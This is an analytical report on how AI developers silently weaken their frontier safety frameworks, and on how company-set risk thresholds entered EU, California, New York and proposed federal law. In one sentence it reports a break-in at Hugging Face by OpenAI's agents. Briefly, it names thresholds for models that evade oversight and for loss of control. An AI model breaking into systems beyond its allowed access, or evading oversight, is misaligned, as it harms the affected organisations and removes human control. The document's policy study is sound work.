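xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other companies' accounts covered revisions with 392 material changes, and the strict silent rate for these was 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent. The gap between the two rates consists of changes that a company mentioned only vaguely. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which does not tell a reader that reviews would become less frequent.

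Some of the unannounced changes were important. In version 2.0 of its framework, Anthropic softened its promise to delay deployment, but Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account of the revision. OpenAI committed in its beta framework to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing its models. Version 2 leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and the company did not include this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

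Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, mostly explaining why it had loosened its commitments, but 58 of the 86 material changes were still silent by the strict standard. In one of these, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A redline does better than a written explanation. When Zhu separately traced Anthropic's next revision, the redline showed all five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment, while the written summaries alone would have left two of the five unclear.

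By the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions that had an account, although some of those seven contained only two or four strengthenings. The gap was largest in Google DeepMind's 2026 revision, where the company fully identified eight of the ten commitments it had strengthened and none of the six it had weakened.

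Under the lenient standard, the difference almost disappears, with companies silent about 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings. The main difference was that, among the changes they did mention, companies described strengthenings more clearly.

These figures depend on judgements that no second person has checked. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. The independent checks also came from Claude models, which applied the codebook Zhu had written. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and whether those changes weakened a commitment. But two of the models reached only about 0.6 on whether a company had announced a change, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

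The disagreements were mostly about whether a change counted as announced or partially announced. Rechecking the disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53 percent in an earlier round of coding to 30 percent, but the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Human coders might change the lenient rate again. Claude shows no obvious sign of having favoured its maker, since version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework has one of the highest shares of weakened commitments.

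### When a threshold loses its number

Zhu found 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds. Companies made 18 percent of these changes without any mention (the lenient silent rate), the lowest share for any type of commitment. The strict silent rate, which also counts changes that companies mentioned without saying how the threshold had changed, was 60 percent. Revisions also removed a number from several thresholds.

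#### Google DeepMind

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) set a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reached it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, released seven months later, requires that the model has "been used" in this way and that progress is substantially faster than "historical rates". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the new version, says the company "sharpened" its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

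The removal of "can" and of the dates matters more than the loss of "2x", which has attracted the most attention. The "2x" was only an example, and Zhu's own codebook does not treat dropping an example as material. Without "can", a model that could greatly speed up research does not reach the threshold until someone has used it to do so, so the warning comes later. Without the dates, the baseline can move. Under the old wording, progress in 2026 at twice the 2020–2024 rate would suggest that the threshold has been crossed. Under the new wording, the company could include the fast recent years in the historical rate and conclude that it has not.

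Google DeepMind may have had good reasons to loosen its thresholds. It wrote in version 2.0 that it had chosen them to be conservative, so it could later relax them in good faith. The revision that loosened them also made the framework stricter in places. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped its own for persuasion, and extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the more advanced research thresholds.

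Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives competitors' behavior more weight in one respect and less in another. It allows the company, when judging a release, to consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Zhu calls this provision new, as does *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It was new for releases, but version 2.0 already allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than widely available ones that had caused no demonstrable severe harm. Version 3.0 also dropped version 2.0's warning that the company's adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules.

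By contrast, the April 2026 revision strengthened more existing commitments (ten) than it weakened (six). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, including one for models that might evade basic oversight. For models that reach its thresholds for weapons, hacking and manipulation, it recommended more protection against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. Anthropic had narrowed its protection against insiders a year earlier. Version 3.1 did not, however, restore the "2x" or the dates to the research threshold.

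#### xAI and Meta

xAI's framework of December 2025 allowed the company to release a model if its "dishonesty rate" on a test called MASK was below one in two. Six months later, xAI replaced this with a general promise to judge whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security". Outsiders can no longer check the result against a number. But the number had offered little protection, since a model that was dishonest in 49 percent of cases would have passed.

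An earlier change at xAI looks worse, because removing a threshold is stronger evidence of bias when a model has just exceeded it than when no model is near it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework, published in February 2025, contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. The company had labelled the first document a draft, so it broke no binding rule.

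Describing Meta's 2026 revision with a single label can be misleading. Meta's thresholds previously covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, according to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now covers models that would "substantially contribute" to one, which should include more models, and adds the danger of losing control of a model.

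Meta also changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and noted the change in its changelog. Under the old rule, staff already had to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so the practical difference may be small. Zhu counted the new rule as weaker but flagged the change as mixed.

Meta had been less open a year earlier. By late March 2025, it had replaced the published file of version 1.1 with an edited one that kept the same version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable existing ones, but the replacement covered only models that exceeded them. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number, and only Meta's had material changes.

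### What the frameworks never defined

Whether a weaker threshold is too weak depends on how much risk the company was willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, looked for a stated limit on acceptable risk when they scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and who oversees the work. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere, which develops models for businesses, to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, before the company dropped its promise to pause.

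Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, with only 22 percent, because it describes the catastrophes it wants to prevent. xAI named a level of harm, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain attacks, but not the probability at which it would consider that risk unacceptable. No company combined a severity with a probability. Without both, outsiders cannot work out how much extra risk Google DeepMind accepted when it rewrote its research threshold, and its own staff may not know either.

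A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. At least one company has already made each of these commitments, which weakens the excuse that stronger commitments are impossible. The excuse is weakest for governance, where the combined best practices would score 75 percent and the median company scored 20 percent. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal audits for decades, so AI companies would not need new science to adopt them. The combined best practices would score only 39 percent for analysing risk, which suggests that some of the methods do not exist yet.

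But making a promise is easier for a company that may never have to keep it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer was not one of the five companies that Stelling and colleagues considered leaders in AI capability. One of these top scorers, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

The scores also do not measure whether a threshold is in the right place. A company can get full marks for defining a threshold clearly and still set it so high that a model would become dangerous before reaching it. Low scores mean that outsiders have little to hold a company to, which makes bias easier to hide but does not establish that it exists.

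### Why direction is not motive

The many reductions in chemical exposure limits suggested that the original limits had been too lax. Repeated weakening of AI companies' commitments could likewise mean that the early ones were too strict, as Koessler and colleagues expected for capability thresholds. It could also mean that the commitments were about right and companies weakened them under commercial pressure.

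The idea that early frameworks were too cautious explains some changes better than others. New evidence about a capability can justify a higher threshold, but is a poor reason to stop saying who makes the decisions. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that oversaw it, while version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function". A reorganisation might explain that change, but better knowledge of AI risk would not. Governance had the most material changes of any category in Zhu's data, at 86, and the highest strict silent rate, at 78 percent.

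Zhu considers two explanations for the changelogs, both from the sociology of organisations. The first is that each specialist in a large organisation sees only part of what is happening, so the staff who write a changelog may record the changes they intended and miss the rest. That would make the record patchy, but it would not make weakenings harder to spot than strengthenings. The second is that organisations may show outsiders a reassuring picture that differs from what they do. Zhu thinks the figures fit this better but does not infer intent, because the people who write changelogs may simply be proud of what they have added. The case for the second explanation is weaker than the gap between 70 and 52 percent suggests, because the lenient rates are nearly equal.

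The biggest obstacle to inferring bias is the lack of a comparison. As Zhu points out, nobody has measured silent revision in other industries, so 64 percent might be normal for documents of this kind. The German loan records included estimates from banks with nothing to gain from a low figure, but there is no similar set of frameworks written and revised by people without a stake in AI companies. The data therefore cannot show how outsiders would have revised the same commitments after learning the same things.

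The timing of changes could provide part of the missing comparison. If companies weaken thresholds mainly because they have learned more, they should do so about as often when their models are far from a threshold as when they are close. If the main reason is cost, they should do so most often just before a model would cross one, as may have happened at xAI. Researchers could begin to check this now, because Zhu has published the dated texts of the frameworks and companies publish some of their models' test results. They would still need the companies' private results to know how close each model was when staff began rewriting the threshold.

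## How company thresholds enter law and what industry participants ask for

Zhu had no frameworks written by disinterested outsiders to compare with the companies' own. A survey allows a rougher comparison, because people inside and outside industry answered the same questions about who should set thresholds and what should happen when a model crosses one. Lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York have since had to answer those questions, and have mostly required companies to set their own thresholds.

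### What industry respondents wanted

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from -2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The researchers came from the OECD, GovAI and the University of Oxford. They invited 379 people in the autumn of 2024, and 166 from universities, government, civil society and business took part.

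| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| AI companies should give input on thresholds | 1.12 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should both set them | -0.03 |
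| Governments alone should set them | -0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them for now, and governments later | -1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set them | -1.43 |

The experts wanted companies to have a say but not control. About a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in business, and the average of -1.43 is low enough to suggest that few of them wanted companies to decide alone either. The near-consensus on conflicts of interest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the statement was only that conflicts *can* influence thresholds. An expert could strongly agree with that and still think every existing threshold was sound.

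Business respondents differed more from the rest on what a threshold should trigger. They averaged -0.17 on whether regulators should use training compute to select models for closer scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79. They agreed only mildly that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33). They were also less inclined to derive capability thresholds from a stated level of unacceptable risk (-0.08, compared with 0.70).

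These answers fit the industry's interests, since each of the three practices would give outsiders more to hold a company to. But industry participants may sincerely dislike compute thresholds. Koessler and colleagues, who don't sell models, also call compute a very imperfect proxy for danger.

The comparison also rests on very few people. The private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report are all multiples of 1/12, and those for other respondents are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests 12 respondents from business and 33 from elsewhere. If so, the scores behind the -0.17 average added up to -2, and two people moving from mild disagreement to neutral would have brought it to zero. The gap on notifying a public body is better supported, but its confidence interval is still wide, from 0.31 to 1.35 points.

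Picking out gaps after seeing the results also risks treating chance differences as real. If the confidence intervals are the usual 95 percent ones, about five of 98 comparisons would exclude zero by chance, and Schuett and colleagues single out five. Business respondents agreed less than the others did in all five, so chance alone is a less likely explanation, and they may have been less supportive of thresholds in general.

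The "private sector" group is also broader than frontier AI developers, because the OECD's network of experts covers business of every kind. The survey's organisers did invite researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the averages don't show whether any of them answered, or whether they answered as their executives would have. The survey suggests that people in business want something different from thresholds, but it doesn't establish that frontier developers caused the difference.

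#### The public's tolerance for risk

How much risk is acceptable is a value judgement, so the public has as good a claim to make it as anyone. The experts were lukewarm about public input, rating it 0.66 on average, compared with 1.43 for input from academics. Some argued that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask the public whether a model can help make a nerve agent, but people don't need technical knowledge to say how likely a disaster would have to be before they wanted the model withheld.

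Thresholds can also be based on the risks people already take, for instance when they drive. The experts were neutral on this approach (-0.02). A driver chooses the risk and benefits from the journey, but a person killed in an attack planned with an AI model may never have used one.

Polls usually don't measure how much AI risk people would accept. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a British survey in which 72 percent of respondents said they needed stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. A legislator can infer from this that voters want rules, but can't tell whether they would accept a yearly risk of catastrophe of one in a thousand or only one in a billion.

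### How companies influence the rules

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy and asked how industry affects it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others, or supply the default standards and measurements. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence through academic research, and nine mentioned the selective release of information. Seven mentioned the kind of status that Kwak thought had swayed bank supervisors.

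Agenda-setting matters most for thresholds because whoever picks the unit of measurement shapes the threshold before anyone argues about the number. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based partly on perplexity. Kaplan replied that perplexity, measured after the first stage of training, does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. Anthropic offered three other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. All of these measures may be useful, but they are also ones that the two companies were willing to publish.

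Westover and Sheffield (2026), writing from outside the companies, place less trust in them and choose a quite different unit from the ones companies choose for themselves. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, they propose limiting the computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable. Because they assume that companies will relabel their work to get around the limit, their definition errs towards counting harmless work as capabilities research. They note that the simplest safe definition would count everything a company does, but they reject it partly because it would leave companies no way to use spare computing power for safety research.

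The interviews are limited because Wei and colleagues spoke to people in academia, government and civil society, but to nobody speaking for industry. The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel of influence, but they don't measure how much it changed any policy. Like Carpenter and Moss, Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if the outcome is against the public interest, so a company persuading officials to adopt a good rule would not qualify.

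Birhane and colleagues are less cautious. They sorted industry tactics into 27 types and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from a collection made by researchers interested in the subject, but in only 3 percent of the 75 Reuters reports found by a systematic search. Two people labelled each article independently, and for 35 of the 100 articles they had no label in common until they discussed it.

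One of the 27 types is a government adopting the industry's framing, for instance by repeating the industry's position and playing down others. Officials who agreed with the industry after weighing the evidence could be placed in the same category, just as a sincere belief in free markets would have looked like cultural capture at the Fed. Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. The study is more useful as a list of things to look for when companies and lawmakers negotiate a particular rule.

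### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act says little about how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice to fill that gap. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Markus Anderljung, who had helped write *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Company staff therefore did not draft the code, whereas at ACGIH they had drafted some chemical limits.

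Companies had better access than other participants. Nearly a thousand people and organisations could comment on drafts of the code, but model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The AI Office said this was because providers were the code's main addressees. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, objected that this gave the largest technology companies a structural advantage. They reported that civil-society groups in large online meetings could often do little more than vote on which questions the chairs should answer.

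The AI Office's reason for giving providers extra time with the chairs is a good one for technical questions, such as how long an evaluation takes or which security measures already exist. Signing the code was voluntary, and it would not have protected anyone if it had been impossible to follow. The reason is weaker when the question is how much risk the public should bear.

Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights were optional. The drafts partly support this. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks to consider, leaving four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

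That change determined which harms would have a threshold, and this may matter more than where any one threshold is set. But it did not loosen the thresholds for the four remaining risks. Including two of those risks also went against the recent practice of OpenAI, a leading developer, which had no threshold for manipulation after April 2025 and had moved self-replication to its research list.

The companies' reactions to the final text, published in July 2025, do not suggest that they had written it to their liking. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. Young's history of the Basel negotiations likewise found that lobbyists can have exceptional access without getting everything they want.

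Even so, the code leaves the position of each threshold to the developer. For every systemic risk it identifies, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must explain why it would accept the risk at a given tier and allow a safety margin. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead. This resembles an arrangement that Schuett and colleagues asked experts about, in which governments set outer bounds and companies set the individual thresholds. The experts' average response was -0.03, as shown in the table.

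The code differs from a voluntary framework mainly because a regulator with legal powers can read a company's reasons. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the Act and restrict or withdraw their models. The code also requires companies to have outside evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become important if few evaluators are qualified, because a company that dislikes outside testing has little reason to help train more.

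### California and New York

In both American states, a bill that could have stopped the release of a dangerous model gave way to one that mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own rules.

California's legislature passed the stronger version, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they emphasised transparency.

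State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, followed much of that advice in Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A July 2025 version would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

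Anthropic endorsed the bill that September and said its requirements would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did. Roach and Rappaport thought ACGIH had set its chemical limits in a similar way, by observing what industry had achieved. Such a law can still do some good. Developers that had published no framework had to write one, and those that already had one now risked a fine of up to $1 million if they ignored it.

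The law also addresses the silent revisions that Zhu counted. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can still loosen any threshold, since the law sets no standard for the justification.

A law that fines companies for breaking their own safety promises gives them a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. Suppose one developer promises to stop a release if testers get past its safeguards in more than 1 percent of attempts, and another promises to use "appropriate" safeguards. If testers succeed in 2 percent of attempts against each model and both developers release anyway, only the first has clearly broken the law. The first developer could lower its legal risk by removing the number from its promise.

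New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by state legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, went through a similar change in a single year. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A court could have applied that standard without looking at the company's own thresholds. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

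Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that closely followed California's law. The amendments removed the bar on deployment and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They also created an office to oversee developers within the state's financial regulator, and California has no such office.

| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
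|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Who sets capability thresholds | Developer, with reasons given to the AI Office | Developer, in public | Developer, in public |
| Can officials block a model under the law? | Yes | No | No |

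The changes in both states moved the law towards the industry's interest after developers and investors campaigned against the stronger versions. That meets two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The third part, a clear account of the public interest that the changes violated, is harder to supply. Newsom's objection to a threshold based on size was reasonable, and later evidence has made it look stronger. But his objection supported covering smaller models too, and SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold while dropping the rule against dangerous releases.

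Industry was divided, so lawmakers who wanted to give it priority would first have had to decide which practitioners to favor. Anthropic supported SB 53 when most of its competitors did not. In New York, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would oppose Bores's campaign for Congress.

### Which Claude models the laws cover

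Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which allows an unusual check of the compute thresholds against actual models. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that many took considerably fewer. The figure included training after the first stage, according to a clarification reported by backslashN. The laws also count this later training.

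SB 53 covers any developer that trains even one model above the threshold. If Anthropic's largest models exceeded it, as they may well have, the company must publish a framework. But developers have to publish a summary of catastrophic risks at release only for models above the threshold, and most of the duties to report incidents are also limited to those models. By Kaplan's figures, most of the year's Claude models would be exempt from these duties, including some that had advanced the frontier. Anthropic publishes test results for its models anyway, but another company in the same position would not have to.

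As an example of the gap, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents outside regulation, IT之家 reported. If he is right, the law did not cover the kind of event it was written to bring to officials' attention.

The RAISE Act has the same 10²⁶ threshold and so the same gap. The version passed in June 2025 also set a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded additional efficient models. But it would have covered some models made by distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A small Claude model distilled from one above the threshold might have counted, while an equally capable model trained efficiently from scratch would not.

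The European threshold is ten times lower and probably covers many more of these models, but the disclosure is too vague to show how many. "Considerably" fewer than 10²⁶ operations could mean 5 × 10²⁵ or 5 × 10²⁴. Both are under California's threshold, but only the first is over Europe's. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it, so a low count does not guarantee an exemption in Europe.

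Lowering the threshold only delays the problem. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to produce this year, and better methods cut the requirement to a third every year. The requirement would fall to about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, below the American threshold, and to 7.4 × 10²⁴ after three years, below the European one. At that rate, a threshold ten times lower covers the capability for about two more years. backslashN saw a wider danger that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would miss developers who no longer need such clusters.

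This episode supports both listening to insiders and not depending on them. Only Anthropic could have supplied the figure, which it used to argue for a stricter law that would cover more of its own models. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure hurt Anthropic competitively.

Anthropic had been asking for the lower threshold since June but released the best evidence for it six months later. Until then, lawmakers had to judge the proposal without knowing how many frontier models fell below the existing threshold. Nothing suggests that Anthropic withheld the figure to influence them, since developers routinely keep such numbers secret from one another. But the effect on lawmakers was the same as in the deliberate cases that Wei and colleagues call information management. The disclosure also covers only models released in 2026, so it does not show whether Anthropic's models were already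 below 10²⁶ when it endorsed SB 53. Other developers have not published comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many of their models the American laws fail to cover.

A law could fix this fairly easily by requiring every large developer to report its training compute to a regulator in confidence, which would give lawmakers the number without revealing it to competitors.

### When strict rules are the suspicion

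Most of the suspected bias in bank rules, chemical limits and company frameworks was towards limits that were too lax. But in the dispute over federal AI law in late 2026, the most prominent accusation was that a leading company wanted rules that were too strict.

The dispute began with employees on 28 July, when more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not propose a particular threshold. The letter is evidence that many insiders wanted more outside control over their industry, although the signatories of such letters are not a representative sample of staff. Ordinary employees also have less to lose from a slowdown than a chief executive does, unless much of their pay is in shares.

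In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. At the end of November, Amodei set out what legislation should contain. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their companies. The government would be able to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

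David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He had made a similar complaint in October about a draft bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which he said Anthropic had written. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

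Sacks meant the kind of capture that Stigler described, in which strict rules keep out rivals. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI use "capture" this way. If complying with a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04 percent of it, and a company with $600 million spends 3.3 percent. The larger company might therefore welcome the rule even if it prevented no accidents.

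Sacks was right that a fixed compute threshold will cover smaller companies over time. For example, if a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training with 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and cheaper chips would lower the cost. Whether the start-up would face the full rules also depends on the law's other criteria. It would not face them under Anthropic's June proposal, because the duties applied only to companies that also exceeded a high level of revenue or research spending.

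His other premise has held up less well. According to EconoTimes, he said at the end of November that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations was about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ associated with leading models. Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that some of the Claude models that had advanced the frontier took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than ten times the proposed threshold. Other companies may well use 10²⁷, but a threshold near that level would have missed several of the year's most capable models.

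Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has a stake in how the law treats start-ups. Wei and colleagues had already questioned whether accusations of capture are sincere when they serve the accuser's interests. Sacks could still be right despite his stake, as could Amodei despite his position. Wei and colleagues' definition suggests that it is better to judge the charge by whether the duties on mid-sized developers would prevent enough harm to justify their cost. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations can be as dangerous as a larger one, a rule that covers it is worth having even if Anthropic also gains, but otherwise the rule mainly protects Anthropic.

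The agreement among the heads of the leading companies is equally ambiguous. Stigler's theory predicts that established firms will support rules that raise the cost of entry, but the people who run those firms would also agree on rules if they had all seen the same alarming results. The details of a proposal are better evidence of which explanation is right than the list of its supporters. Giving the government power to block training would hurt the largest developers most, because they do the most advanced training, whereas costly paperwork required of every developer would hurt them least.

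Critics more worried about AI than Amodei thought his plan favoured the industry in the opposite way. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the plan a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Amodei had ruled out a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

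Commercial interest alone can't easily explain the gap between a wait of 60 to 90 days and a slowdown of many years. Lifland and Amodei disagree about how soon researchers will learn to make very powerful AI safe, and about whether China would use a pause to get ahead. But Amodei's company would lose most of its business prospects under Lifland's plan and could easily operate under its own. The company's plan could also set the agenda, even if every argument in Amodei's essay is sound. If Congress treats that plan as the strict option and Sacks's objections as the lenient one, it may never seriously consider anything stricter.

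### Who would decide under the bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, a power that California and New York had dropped.

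The bills differ in how much they would let developers decide. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies' own thresholds would probably continue to guide most decisions until the regulator intervened. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A developer could still have its own thresholds, but it would have to convince someone else that the model was safe enough.

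The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest in giving the government independent access to the evidence. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This liability would narrow the gap between the risk a firm will take and the risk society would accept. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. To do that, officials would have to choose a measure of capability, and the measures available so far come largely from OpenAI and Anthropic.

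Moving the decision to a federal regulator would address the developers' direct financial stake, but the regulator would still have to learn from them what the test results mean, as the New York Fed had to learn about swaps from Bankers Trust. Government evaluators with their own access could reduce that dependence. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and until then officials would have to rely largely on what developers chose to tell them.

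## What the cases share and when deferring to an interested expert pays

How far officials should defer to a developer's staff depends on how biased the staff are and how badly officials would decide without them. Banking, chemicals and medicine offer some evidence about the bias, and economists have worked out how to weigh it against the value of their expertise.

### How the cases compare

| | Did outcomes later expose errors? | Was there an independent estimate? | Did insiders gain from a looser line? | Could outsiders see the change? |
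|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision before 2008 | Yes, in the crisis | Rarely | Yes | New rules, yes; lenient examinations, no |
| Banks' internal models | Yes, within a year | Yes, from other banks | Yes | No |
| Chemical exposure limits | Yes, sometimes after many years | For some chemicals | Yes | The limit, yes; the company data, often not |
| Disease definitions | Partly | Rarely | Yes, from counting more people as ill | Yes |
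| AI companies' frameworks | Not for catastrophes | In part, from METR and others | Usually | The wording, yes; the test results, often not |
| Compute thresholds in law | Not yet | Rarely | Depends on the company | Yes |

The evidence of bias is strongest for banks' internal models, because researchers had a record of defaults and estimates for the same borrowers from banks with nothing to gain from a low figure. For bank supervision, they had a disastrous outcome but no comparison group of supervisors free from the same pressures, so people still argue about whether officials were captured or sincerely wrong. Since the strength of the evidence depends heavily on what researchers could measure, the weaker evidence about AI thresholds is no reason to think the thresholds are less biased than the bank models were.

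The most important similarity between AI companies and the banks is that both estimate the risk of their own products and can gain a lot from a slightly lower estimate. Officials in both fields also depend on the industry to explain complicated methods. But three differences affect how bias would arise and whether anyone would notice it.

The most obvious is that AI has no record of catastrophes to compare with the German defaults.

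The cases also differ in what outsiders can see. Only a bank and its supervisors could see its estimate for a particular loan fall. AI companies publish the wording of their thresholds, so anyone can compare the old version with the new one. But most of the evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold stays private. A company that wanted to avoid a threshold would therefore attract less attention by testing its model less rigorously than by rewriting the threshold.

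AI insiders have also acted against their companies' immediate interest more visibly than the banks did. OpenAI treated Astra as having reached its highest threshold, and Anthropic activated stronger safeguards before it had proof that they were necessary. The German banks' estimates for the loans that affected their capital were too low in every year of the study. This suggests that bias at AI companies is less uniform, but the two AI decisions were public and put the companies' reputations at stake, while the German estimates were private.

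### Why a biased expert gives vague advice

The standard theory of biased advice comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an expert knows a fact, a listener has to act on it, and both know how their goals differ. They showed that the expert will in effect reveal only a range that contains the truth.

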